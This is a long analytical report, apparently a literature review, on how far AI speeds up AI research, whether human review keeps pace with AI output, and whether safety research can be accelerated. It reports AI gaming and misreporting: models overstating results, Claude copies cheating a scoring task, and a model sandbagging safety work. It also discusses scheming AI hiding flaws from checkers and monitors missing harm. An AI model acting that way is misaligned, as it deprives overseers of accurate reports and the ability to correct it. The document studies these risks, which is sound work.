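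Kwa's formula also assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, but they may just enjoy coding with AI. On the other hand, AI probably helps with more than code, and even a 1.3-fold speedup of the non-coding half of the work would raise the basic estimate from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa settles on about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

Anthropic's later figures are much larger. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) cites a securities filing that says Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

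We can infer less about uplift from this figure than from the earlier one. Kwa's estimate was stable because the elasticity happens to make almost no difference when the increase is about eightfold. For a 45-fold increase, the same formula gives an uplift of 3.7 if the elasticity is 0.5, 6.7 if it is 1, and 12 if it is 2. There is also more reason to suspect that some of the code has little value when each engineer produces more than anyone could read.

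In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The upward trend is hard to dismiss, but the share of work Claude leads doesn't measure how much faster research is going, since Claude may mainly lead the work that was easiest to hand over.

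Surveys are an easy way to estimate how much AI speeds up research, but their results are hard to trust. When METR (2026) surveyed people about their use of AI, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them about 20 percent slower.

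The most reliable way to measure how much AI speeds up work is a trial that randomly assigns tasks to be done with or without it. Such trials get harder to run as AI becomes more useful, because developers avoid submitting tasks they don't want to do without AI. METR (2026) found that this had begun to happen. One developer avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without. A trial that leaves out those tasks will understate AI's effect.

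### Evidence of a smaller effect

By contrast, the AI laboratory Google DeepMind found no significant speedup in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026). Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to additional computing power and organisational investment.

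Both companies may be right about themselves. Anthropic may have handed more of its research to AI, and METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers together is roughly what we would expect if only some were accelerating. The difference may also arise because each company built its own index. DeepMind's position has already become less clear. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu, in an interview published in late November, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

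Direct tests of AI as a researcher also give modest results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which had the advantage of already knowing about the human method, came closer but did not fully solve the task.

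Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions from work that people had done but not yet published. The agents did all of the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results.

These tests measure whether AI can do research alone, while uplift is how much faster people work with it. Someone who supplies the ideas and leaves the engineering to an agent could work much faster even if the agent fails both tests. Consistent with this, METR reported that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers saw "signs of life".

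The tests are harder to reconcile with a tenfold uplift than with a two- or threefold one. If the steps of research have to stay in fixed proportions, Amdahl's law implies that a tenfold uplift requires AI to help with at least nine-tenths of the work, but coding used to be only about half of it. If researchers can shift towards code with an elasticity of 1, they would need to produce a hundred times as much code to get a tenfold uplift. Either AI is now speeding up much of the thinking too, or Cotra's calculation overstates the uplift.

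### Is computing power for experiments the bottleneck?

That calculation could overstate the uplift if it underestimates the growth in computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10 percent of its research computing power on final training runs, and the other 90 percent on experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If researchers can't test ideas without this computing power, speeding up their coding will soon stop helping.

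In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to measure how well researchers and computing power substitute for each other. They used data from four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024. As computing power became cheaper relative to researchers, the companies' purchases gave some indication of how easily one could replace the other.

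Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of the model. When they counted all research computing power alike, it appeared to be a good substitute for labour. When they took into account that experiments have to grow with the largest models, the two inputs appeared to be complements, so that a shortage of either would hold back research. Full-size experiments had come to need much more computing power, so the companies' extra computing power was enough for fewer of them than it seemed.

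The choice between these versions depends on whether small experiments reveal what will work in large models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a reason to doubt that they do. Much of the measured improvement in training methods may come from a handful of changes that help more at larger scales, and researchers might miss their value in a small experiment. According to the same analysis, relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change estimates of software progress by close to a factor of ten.

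Davidson (2026), of the research group Forethought, argues in *Updates from METR report* that Anthropic's experience rules out computing power as a strict bottleneck on AI progress. Davidson reasons that AI has sped up research labour while computing power has grown at its old pace. If computing power were a strict bottleneck, the extra labour would have made little difference, but progress roughly doubled. Davidson always found it more plausible that the bottleneck would appear later, and METR's result doesn't exclude that. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

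The argument depends on computing power having grown at its old pace. Tadepalli (2026) disputes this in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in that used for research. A company whose researchers can test more ideas has strong reason to give them more chips. One researcher told METR that the team was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute".

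Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive and the company responds by giving them K times as much computing power. With Redwood Research's exponents, progress in methods rises by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45, which equals K. Labour accounts for 55 percent of the gain and computing power for 45 percent. If METR's figure of 80 percent is split in the same proportions, AI accounts for 44 percent of the acceleration and computing power for 36 percent.

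Tadepalli acknowledges that the calculation assumes Anthropic can keep buying computing power at a constant cost. If the cost of additional computing power rises steeply, the company will buy less and AI will account for more of the acceleration. To bring AI's share back up to 80 percent, the cost would have to rise about 2.5-fold with each doubling of computing power. METR may also have counted the additional computing power as part of AI's effect, since researchers would have had less use for it without AI. That would be a reasonable choice, but it would hide how much the acceleration depends on chips.

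The estimate of researcher uplift also depends on how this dispute is resolved. Cotra squares the speedup in methods to get the uplift because she assumes that experiments get no additional computing power. If computing power instead grows in step with labour, a 2.5-fold speedup in methods requires only a 2.5-fold uplift, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. That happens to match Kwa's central estimate from code. Anthropic could largely settle the dispute by publishing how much its research computing power has grown since 2024.

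### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

A one-time doubling of research speed is very different from a speed that keeps rising. Better AI speeds up research, and faster research produces better AI, but each round may add less than the one before. Acceleration sustains itself if progress would keep getting faster even with the number of researchers and the amount of computing power held fixed.

Cunningham and colleagues break this loop into three links: how much AI improvements increase the amount of research done, how much that research improves training methods, and how much better methods improve AI. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in the result when its cause changes by one percent. The product of the three elasticities is the strength of the loop, and acceleration sustains itself if that product is above 1.

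Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, they calculate that this requires each additional point to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been about 9 percent since coding agents arrived, so the loop is around three-fifths as strong as it needs to be. They published this in September 2026, before METR's assessment, and noted that the gain per point had been rising.

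Tadepalli puts the odds close to even that AI will improve fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In that model, AI must both become able to do more kinds of research task and get more work out of each unit of computing power. Broader ability alone would spread the same chips over more tasks, while with greater efficiency alone, the tasks that still need people would hold back progress. Tadepalli scores each kind of improvement so that anything above 1 is fast enough, and estimates 3.45 for ability but only 1.07 for efficiency. The 95 percent interval for efficiency is 0.45 to 2.52.

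Acceleration sustained itself in 49 percent of the simulations. It did so in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. But the model leaves out computing power for experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of chips would stop the acceleration.

Cotra warns that if the recent acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson finds the evidence for compounding real but not overwhelming, and thinks it could still go either way. Even without compounding, Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster, which would already be more than society could handle.

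## Can people check AI's work as fast as it is produced?

Faster research and faster coding help only if somebody can tell the good work from the bad. Oversight bandwidth is the amount of AI output that people can properly check in a given time. When AI produces more than that, either the work waits for a reviewer, which slows AI down, or it goes ahead with less checking, and checking falls behind as a safeguard.

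### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models an economy in which AI makes work cheap but checking it stays expensive. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) The paper compares these two costs for every task.

Automating a task costs i/K, where i ranks tasks from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest) and K measures computing power together with the knowledge AI can draw on. Firms automate a task when this cost is less than w, the wage of a person who could do it. The share of tasks worth automating is therefore wK, up to a maximum of 1, so doubling K might raise the share from 30 to 60 percent.

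The cost of checking a task is proportional to the time before anyone can tell whether the work was good, which is milliseconds for some programming errors and years for an investment. It is inversely proportional to the checker's experience. Firms pay for a check only if it costs less than their budget, so they don't check tasks where the delay is too long. If reviewers' experience halves and nothing else changes, the longest delay at which firms will pay for a check also halves, for example from two years to one.

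Catalini and colleagues include the whole delay in the cost of review because they reason that the reviewer remains responsible until the outcome becomes clear. This fits an auditor who would have to pay for a mistake better than an ordinary employee, whose hour of review costs an hour's pay even if the outcome stays unclear for years.

The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks worth automating minus the share people can afford to check. In the model, AI takes over nearly every task as computing power grows, but the cost of human checking doesn't depend on computing power, so the gap widens. The derivation is sound, but it assumes that more computing power doesn't make human checking cheaper. Automated tests don't contradict this assumption, because the model treats any check a machine can do as ordinary work that AI can take over. That leaves, by definition, only the checks people must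 do themselves, and the size of that remainder can't be derived from the model.

The size of the gap can also be misleading. Suppose AI can cheaply do 40 percent of tasks and people can afford to check 50 percent. The gap is then minus 10 points, but if the two sets of tasks don't overlap, people can't afford to check any of the tasks AI can do cheaply. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and say the danger comes from tasks that AI can do cheaply and people can't afford to check.

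They also expect reviewers to become less experienced. In the model, people gain experience through routine work and deliberate practice, and lose a fixed fraction of it each year. If all their experience comes from routine work and AI takes on half of that work, their experience eventually halves and checking costs twice as much. If they also practise, their experience falls by less. These results follow from the formula, but the reduction in people's routine work is an assumption. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI* cites research that found employment among younger workers in AI-exposed jobs had fallen by around 16 percent. This is consistent with the assumption, though the research measured employment and not the skill of future reviewers.

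Firms may also choose to check too little, because a firm that would bear only part of the harm from a mistake has reason to spend little on checking. Catalini and colleagues therefore favour liability rules and compulsory insurance that would make firms pay for more of the harm.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, enjoyed the paper but had doubts about its economics. In *Import AI 447*, he suspected that the theory sections were there more "for the performance of theory" than to support the argument (Clark, 2026). The model was not fitted to data, so it can suggest which way the gap will move but not how fast.

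### Human effort that grows with the task

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, reaches a similar conclusion by breaking a task into E decisions. A fraction ν of them are new to the AI, so a person has to explain what they want. People also have to check the AI's output, correct its errors and divide the task into pieces it can handle. If each of these activities costs a constant amount per decision, total human effort is

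H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E,

where the three c terms stand for checking, correcting and dividing.

A better AI reduces the human effort needed per decision, but a task with twice as many decisions still takes twice the effort. In one of Liang's simulations, 30 percent of the decisions were new and each took one unit of effort to explain. Improving the AI cut total human effort from 0.84 to 0.36 units per decision, but effort still grew in proportion to the size of the task.

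Liang acknowledges that this proportionality is an assumption. Tests or formal proofs could keep the effort of checking constant however long the output is, and an AI that learned during a task would need fewer and fewer explanations. But even with perfect checking, people would still have to decide what they want, because they can know that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one.

Small error rates add up over long tasks. An AI that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37 percent of the time. A person who wants at least an 80 percent chance of no mistakes between checks has to check its work every 22 steps. At 95 percent reliability they have to check every 4 steps, and at 99.9 percent every 223. By this calculation, making errors ten times rarer makes the necessary checks about ten times rarer, though Liang describes the benefit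 of greater reliability as only logarithmic.

A fixed number of people can keep up if the effort of checking each piece of work falls as fast as the amount of work grows. If code output per engineer rises 45-fold, as it has at Anthropic, checking each line has to become 45 times quicker.

### Why overload comes suddenly

Suppose a reviewer can handle an average of 10 items a day, and that both the arrival of new items and the time each one takes vary at random. In the standard model of such a queue, the average delay in days, including the review itself, is

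delay = 1 / (capacity − arrivals).

With 8 arrivals a day, the average delay is half a day. With 9.5 it is 2 days, and with 9.9 it is 10 days. At 11 arrivals a day, the delay keeps growing because the backlog increases by an average of one item a day. After 100 working days, about 100 items are waiting, which is ten days' work.

If a reviewer can check 10 items a day, going from 8 to 9.5 arrivals a day increases the workload by less than a fifth but makes the delay four times as long. The reviewer can't save idle time from a quiet morning for a busy afternoon, and the less spare capacity they have, the longer they take to clear a burst of work. A team can therefore seem to cope well until shortly before it is overwhelmed. Small increases in capacity also help a lot near the limit. At 9.5 arrivals a day, raising capacity from 10 to 11 cuts the delay from two days to two-thirds of a day.

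But reviewers can also shorten the queue by checking less carefully. If they spend half as long on each item, their capacity doubles to 20 items a day, and even with 11 items arriving a day, each waits only about a ninth of a day. A short queue may mean reviewers have better tools, or it may mean they have stopped reading closely. So evidence on overload has to cover how carefully people check and how much they skip, as well as how long work waits.

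### What has happened to code review

Programmers usually propose a change to shared code in a pull request. Colleagues can read the change, comment on it, and approve or reject it before someone merges it into the program.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, and by the end of the study period it labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-written.

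| Measure at the company | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of people reviewing, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before, but the typical reviewer still commented on only about three a month. Most of the extra reviews were approvals without a comment. Judging by these figures, the number of pull requests with a human reviewer's comment appears to have risen about 1.7-fold, while the total rose 3.1-fold. If a comment is a sign of careful reading, oversight bandwidth grew much less than output, and most of its growth came from having more reviewers. Comments are an imperfect sign,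 since a careful reader may find nothing to criticise.

The company avoided a growing backlog partly by checking less. After developers adopted AI tools, the average review time for their work rose by only about 10%. Slow reviewers did little to hold back AI because the company could merge changes without human review.

He and colleagues found no sign that quality suddenly fell. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, and AI-written changes didn't lead to an unusual number of bug fixes. Perhaps many of the changes never needed a careful human review. But the researchers point out that these measures would miss hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

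*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company, conducted in July and August 2026. Of those asked, 56 percent said keeping up with reviews had become harder since people began writing code with AI, while 22 percent said it had become easier. Forty-seven percent said they more often fell short of the thorough review they wanted to give, and 49 percent said they more often met developers who couldn't explain their own changes. Only about 9 percent of the people invited took part, and overworked reviewers may have been more likely to respond.

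Most respondents to a trade-press survey in LeadDev's *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026) did not say that AI had made reviews longer. Forty-seven percent said it had made no difference to how long reviews took, 24 percent said reviews took less time and 29 percent said they took longer.

AI-written changes may also need more checking than human-written ones. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study by Zhong and colleagues, which found that people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review on AI-generated code. LeadDev reports that CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, found an average of 10.8 problems in AI-generated pull requests and 6.5 in human ones. CodeRabbit's figures come from only 470 pull requests, and the company benefits if customers worry about AI-written code.

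### How much does nobody review?

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub and found no recorded review for 61 percent of them. AI did all the reviewing for many of the rest, so by the paper's counts a person reviewed about 16 percent of the 33,596.

This doesn't show that people check agents less than they check each other, because many of the agents' changes were in projects that review few changes. In projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, people reviewed 30 percent of the agents' pull requests and 31 percent of the humans'. However, about a quarter of people's comments on the agents' work were instructions to an AI, such as to fix an error. Some developers may also have read an agent's code without leaving a record.

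*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14 percent, close to the share for human-written ones. But in 40 percent of cases, the only person who examined the agent's work was the developer who had started the agent. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

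Code that people write with AI's help may get less scrutiny. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 percent of merged pull requests produced by people and AI together received no outside review or comment.

In some projects, the need for human approval still limits agents. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared agent-written and human-written changes in five projects. Once an outside reviewer had approved a change, developers merged about 95 percent of both kinds. Without that approval, they merged 61 percent of the human-written changes but only 12 percent of the agent-written ones, almost all of which came from one agent, Devin. Approval was therefore much closer to a requirement for Devin than for people, who often merged their own work.

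Waiting times vary widely between agents. In *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), accepted changes by GitHub Copilot took 17.2 hours to review, compared with 3.9 hours for human ones, while reviews of changes by OpenAI's Codex were about ten times faster. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that developers generally merged agents' changes sooner than people's, though the difference was negligible.

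*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked the same 400 people as they repeatedly reviewed agents' work over seven months in 2025. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, and the approval rate rose from 30 to 37 percent. From their earliest reviews to their latest, the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent. This is what we would expect if their backlogs were growing and they were reading each item less closely.

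Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over those months, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. But the agents may have improved, which would make it reasonable to approve more of their work with fewer comments. Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality directly, and the longer waits might reflect changes in when agents submitted their work.

### When a machine can do the checking

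Checking can keep pace with AI when a machine can do the checking, and mathematics is the clearest case. In a computer-checked proof, every step is written in a formal language, and a program tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic. The test doesn't depend on who found the proof or how.

*Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. If every agent worked throughout, that was 880,000 hours of work, or about 440 years for one person working full time. Nobody had to read all those attempts, because a computer could check the finished proof.

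People still have to check that the formal statement is the one they meant to prove, since a flawless proof of the wrong statement would also pass. There may also be problems that a proof checker can't detect, such as a failure to credit earlier work. In October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that the mathematical theory behind the strong nuclear force is well defined. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026) accepted the result but said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it relied on.

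*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes converting Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from another programming language to Rust. Anthropic's Claude converted about 535,000 lines in 11 days, supervised by one engineer. At an assumed 400 lines an hour, one person would need about 33 forty-hour weeks just to read that much code. But a rewrite should behave like the original program, and a computer can test whether it does.

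Tests can miss problems that nobody thought to test for. A developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues described an AI-written fix that solved one problem but would have spoiled how people viewed their email almost all the time. The team noticed the problem only after accepting the change.

Proofs and rewrites are also unusually easy to check because somebody has already defined success. Mathematicians had stated the Navier–Stokes problem precisely, and the old version of Bun showed what the new one should do. A company designing a new product, or deciding whether an AI system is safe to release, has no such standard.

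Even a perfect check doesn't give people understanding, because a computer can confirm that a theorem is true long before mathematicians understand why. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Terence Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding them. In their view, AI companies harm mathematics by treating its famous problems as a benchmark.

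Code review has also been a way for people to learn. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 62 percent said that reviews now felt less like a chance to mentor the author, while 19 percent disagreed. On whether reviews had become less useful for understanding the code as a whole, 43 percent agreed and 38 percent disagreed. Losing that understanding would make later checks harder, because people who don't know how a system works can confirm that it passed its tests but may not know which tests are missing.

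### Can AI check AI?

The main reply to these worries is that AI can also check work that has no formal proof or complete set of tests. If AI speeds up checking as much as production, the queue of unchecked work need not grow. In Catalini and colleagues' model, the costs of automation and AI checking both fall as computing power grows.

AI reviewers seem to save time, but it is less clear that they improve the result. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 projects. Reviewers often reached decisions faster when AI agents took part, but the quality of review did not improve to match.

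In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 78 percent of respondents thought AI had made their reviews better and 68 percent thought it had made them faster. Yet people who used AI for reviewing found it no easier to keep up than people who didn't. This may be because those with the most to review were the most likely to use it, and they might have fallen further behind without it.

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that developers merged 45 percent of pull requests that only AI had reviewed, compared with 68 percent of those that only people had reviewed. It also found that many of the AI comments on rejected pull requests contained little useful information. But people may choose to review the more promising pull requests, so the lower merge rate doesn't show that AI reviews are worse.

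An AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI whose work it checks. Suppose an AI makes a serious error in 20 of every 1,000 pieces of work. If a checker catches 90 percent of them, 2 errors get through. But if it tends to accept the same false claims as the AI that wrote them, it might catch only 20 percent, and 16 would get through. Testing the checker on errors made by people might not reveal this weakness.

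Catalini and colleagues assume that shared blind spots make AI checking far less reliable than human checking, but they don't measure the effect. Its size probably depends on how the check works. If a model writes code, a second copy of it that reads the code will probably miss more of the mistakes than a different model that runs the code and looks at what happens.

People can estimate how often an AI checker fails by examining a random sample of the work it has approved. The sample doesn't have to grow with the total, so human effort doesn't have to increase in proportion to output, as it does in Liang's model. Sampling works well for common errors but poorly for rare disasters. If people examine 3,000 randomly chosen items and find no serious failures, they can be about 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. At a rate just below that, a million items would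 still contain almost a thousand serious failures.

Sampling also works only if people can recognise a failure when they see one, which is hardest where AI is more capable than they are. If an AI were trying to deceive them, it could hide flaws where they wouldn't think to look, and an AI checker with the same goals might help it. Reading a model's internals might expose the deception, if researchers understood them well enough. Automated monitors still miss some harmful behaviour, so a developer who relies on them has to trust that what they miss is rare or does little harm.

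## Can safety research be sped up as much as capability research?

If AI sped up safety research as much as capability research, the results would arrive in the same order as before, only sooner. The two main reasons to expect a smaller speedup for safety research are that it may depend on long chains of ideas that extra workers can't shorten, and that it may lack the clear scores that make a task easy to hand to an AI.

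### Does safety need more thinking in sequence?

In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) concluded that slower economic growth was good for safety. He expected friendly AI, meaning AI that reliably pursues human goals, to need more mathematics and more insights that build on one another, while people could assemble an unfriendly AI from many separately built parts. More researchers and computing power would therefore speed up unfriendly AI more than friendly AI. Yudkowsky would have preferred unfriendly AI to be due in 2055 rather than 2035.

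One critic replied that this conclusion required a long list of claims to all be true, and put the chance of that below 1 percent. Yudkowsky answered that any event, even a moon landing, looks improbable if you list enough supposedly necessary steps. Another critic pointed out that chip research already had plenty of money while safety research had very little, so economic growth might help safety more.

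Nate Soares (2022) gives a numerical example of the argument in *A note about differential technological development*. Suppose alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Many people can share 900 of them in five-year pieces, but the other 100 are four problems that each take 25 years of sequential work. Different people can work on the four problems at the same time, but alignment still takes at least 25 years, however many people work on it. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. If a project completes all 900 shareable years of work but brings AGI forward by two years, AGI arrives a year before alignment can be finished.

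T_A/T_B is 26/25, so by the race condition from the start of this report, capability research could be sped up only 4 percent more than the longest chain of safety research. These numbers are only an illustration, though. If the longest chain took ten years, capability research could go 2.6 times faster even if the chain weren't sped up at all.

The argument therefore depends on how much safety research is sequential. Soares considers theories of how minds work the clearest case of sequential research, because researchers may have to find the right concepts before they can ask the right questions. They can much more easily divide up the work of observing how existing AI systems behave, testing models for dangerous abilities, attacking them to find weaknesses, and training out known faults.

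A critic noted that Soares's examples of sequential work came from mathematics and theory, while engineering can absorb many more people, as wartime projects have shown. The reply was that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem, and that large numbers of engineers could help once somebody had worked out what to build. The two sides disagree about whether alignment needs a deep theory. If a rough set of techniques is enough to align the next generation of AI, that generation can help to align the one after it, and nobody may need to finish the 25 years of sequential work first.

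An AI that thinks ten times faster than a person could finish 25 years of sequential research in two and a half years, if it could do the work. So the sequential argument now depends on whether AI can do theoretical safety research well.

### Does AI mainly speed up work that has a score?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by the quality of its feedback. What he calls "number-go-up" research has a score to raise, such as the share of attacks that a model resists. Other experimental research produces evidence that people have to interpret. Conceptual research consists mostly of thinking, and often no experiment can show whether the thinking is right. AI should help most with number-go-up research, because it can try hundreds of ideas and keep the best, and developers can train it on such tasks.

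In 2026, one forecaster used this idea to predict the order in which AI would speed up ten areas of research tenfold. The forecaster scored each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, combining personal judgement with ratings from three AI models. Clear feedback and a low need for computing power counted most, with a weight of 2.5 each. Reliance on routine engineering rather than new insight had a weight of 1.5, and short tasks had a weight of 1. Commercial incentives, the risk of sabotage by the AI doing the research, and the amount of available data were each weighted 0.5 or less.

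| Research area | Clear feedback | Low need for computing power | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety** | | | |
| Interpretability | 3.9 | 7.9 | 5.5 |
| Alignment theory | 1.4 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| Supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors | 3.9 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| Control (limiting the harm an untrustworthy AI can do) | 4.4 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 3.6 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
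| **Capability** | | | |
| Better methods for initial training | 7.5 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| Better methods for later training | 7.4 | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Making training data | 6.0 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Software that helps agents use tools | 7.5 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| Making training and use cheaper | 9.1 | 5.3 | 7.1 |

The capability areas average 6.45 and the safety areas 5.21, so the forecaster expects most capability research to reach a tenfold speedup first. Initial training is an exception because it needs so much computing power that extra research labour helps less.

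The result is sensitive to the weights. The two averages would be equal if the weight on computing power were about 5.4 instead of 2.5. Clear feedback favours capability research by about 4.1 points on average, while the low need for computing power favours safety research by about 3.6. These two factors nearly cancel out, so most of the gap comes from the others. The scores measure how well an area suits AI, not how much faster it would go, so we can't use them to estimate how far safety research would lag.

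A scheming AI, meaning one that secretly pursues its own goals while pretending to cooperate, would have more reason to sabotage safety research than capability research. A critic objected that there was a good chance the AIs doing the research would not be scheming, in which case safety research might keep pace. The forecaster replied that removing the sabotage factor would not change the conclusion. On the published scores, the gap would shrink from 1.24 points to about 0.94.

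The same critic argued that feedback on capability research will get slower. Once an AI can do most tasks that take a week, checking whether a new version is better may take a long time, unless researchers find a quick substitute, while many safety experiments would still take minutes or hours. Another reader suggested that some safety work needs quantity more than quality. For example, researchers who build monitors for AI sabotage can use thousands of mediocre examples of sabotage.

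A safety researcher's estimates show how much feedback matters. *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* predicted that better tools alone could make one interpretability project three to five times faster. The team spent much of its time running variants of an experiment on toy models, looking at the results and trying again. Two months later, the researcher lowered the estimate to 1.5 to 2 times. The research topic was the same, but the team had moved to real models, where runs took more than three hours instead of less than one and the results were harder to judge. These estimates are one person's guesses about one project.

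### Giving safety research more scores

If people tend to automate work that has clear scores, safety researchers can try to create more such scores. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) calls for a large benchmark, or standard set of tests, covering many kinds of safety research. Benchmarks for automated capability research already exist, and companies sell tasks for training AI to do that research. Safety research has only small or specialised benchmarks, such as AuditBench, which tests methods for finding hidden faults in models.

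A larger benchmark would help researchers decide which tasks they can give to each model, and would give AI companies a ranking to compete on. It might also reveal sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. According to frmsaul, OpenAI recently disclosed that it had caught its model GPT-6 Astra sandbagging on safety research tasks. A model that sandbagged only on safety tasks would slow safety research relative to capability research, even if it were equally good at both.

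Some safety research questions are hard to score, such as whether a safety technique will still work on more capable models. People also have to decide which scores are worth raising. A poor benchmark could make matters worse if developers mistook a higher score for a safer model.

### What happened when AI did safety research

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways a weak model could train a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who supervise an AI more capable than themselves. A method scores 0 if the strong model does no better than the weak model, and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers.

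Two human researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and scored 0.23. The Claude copies reached 0.97 after another five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The copies worked 800 hours in total, about seven times the 112 hours that two people would work in a week at eight hours a day.

The best method from this experiment worked well on mathematics, scoring 0.94, but scored only 0.47 on code. The next best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made results on code worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. It tried only one method, with simple scoring, so other approaches might still work.

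Some copies also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the strong model choose that answer. Anthropic disqualified such entries. Anthropic had picked this research problem because it had a single objective score, which most alignment problems lack.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested more carefully whether results carried over. They had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to reduce ten known faults in small models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each fault, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once without seeing the test questions. A method that failed to improve any one of the benchmarks got a combined score of zero, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly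 harmed the model's general abilities.

For all ten faults, the agents' best method also improved results on a benchmark they had not been told about. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and to almost all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When agents tried to improve only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over.

For seven of the faults, 28 experienced safety researchers also proposed training methods, with up to eight hours to develop each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so the comparison is better evidence for the value of many cheap trials than for the quality of AI's ideas.

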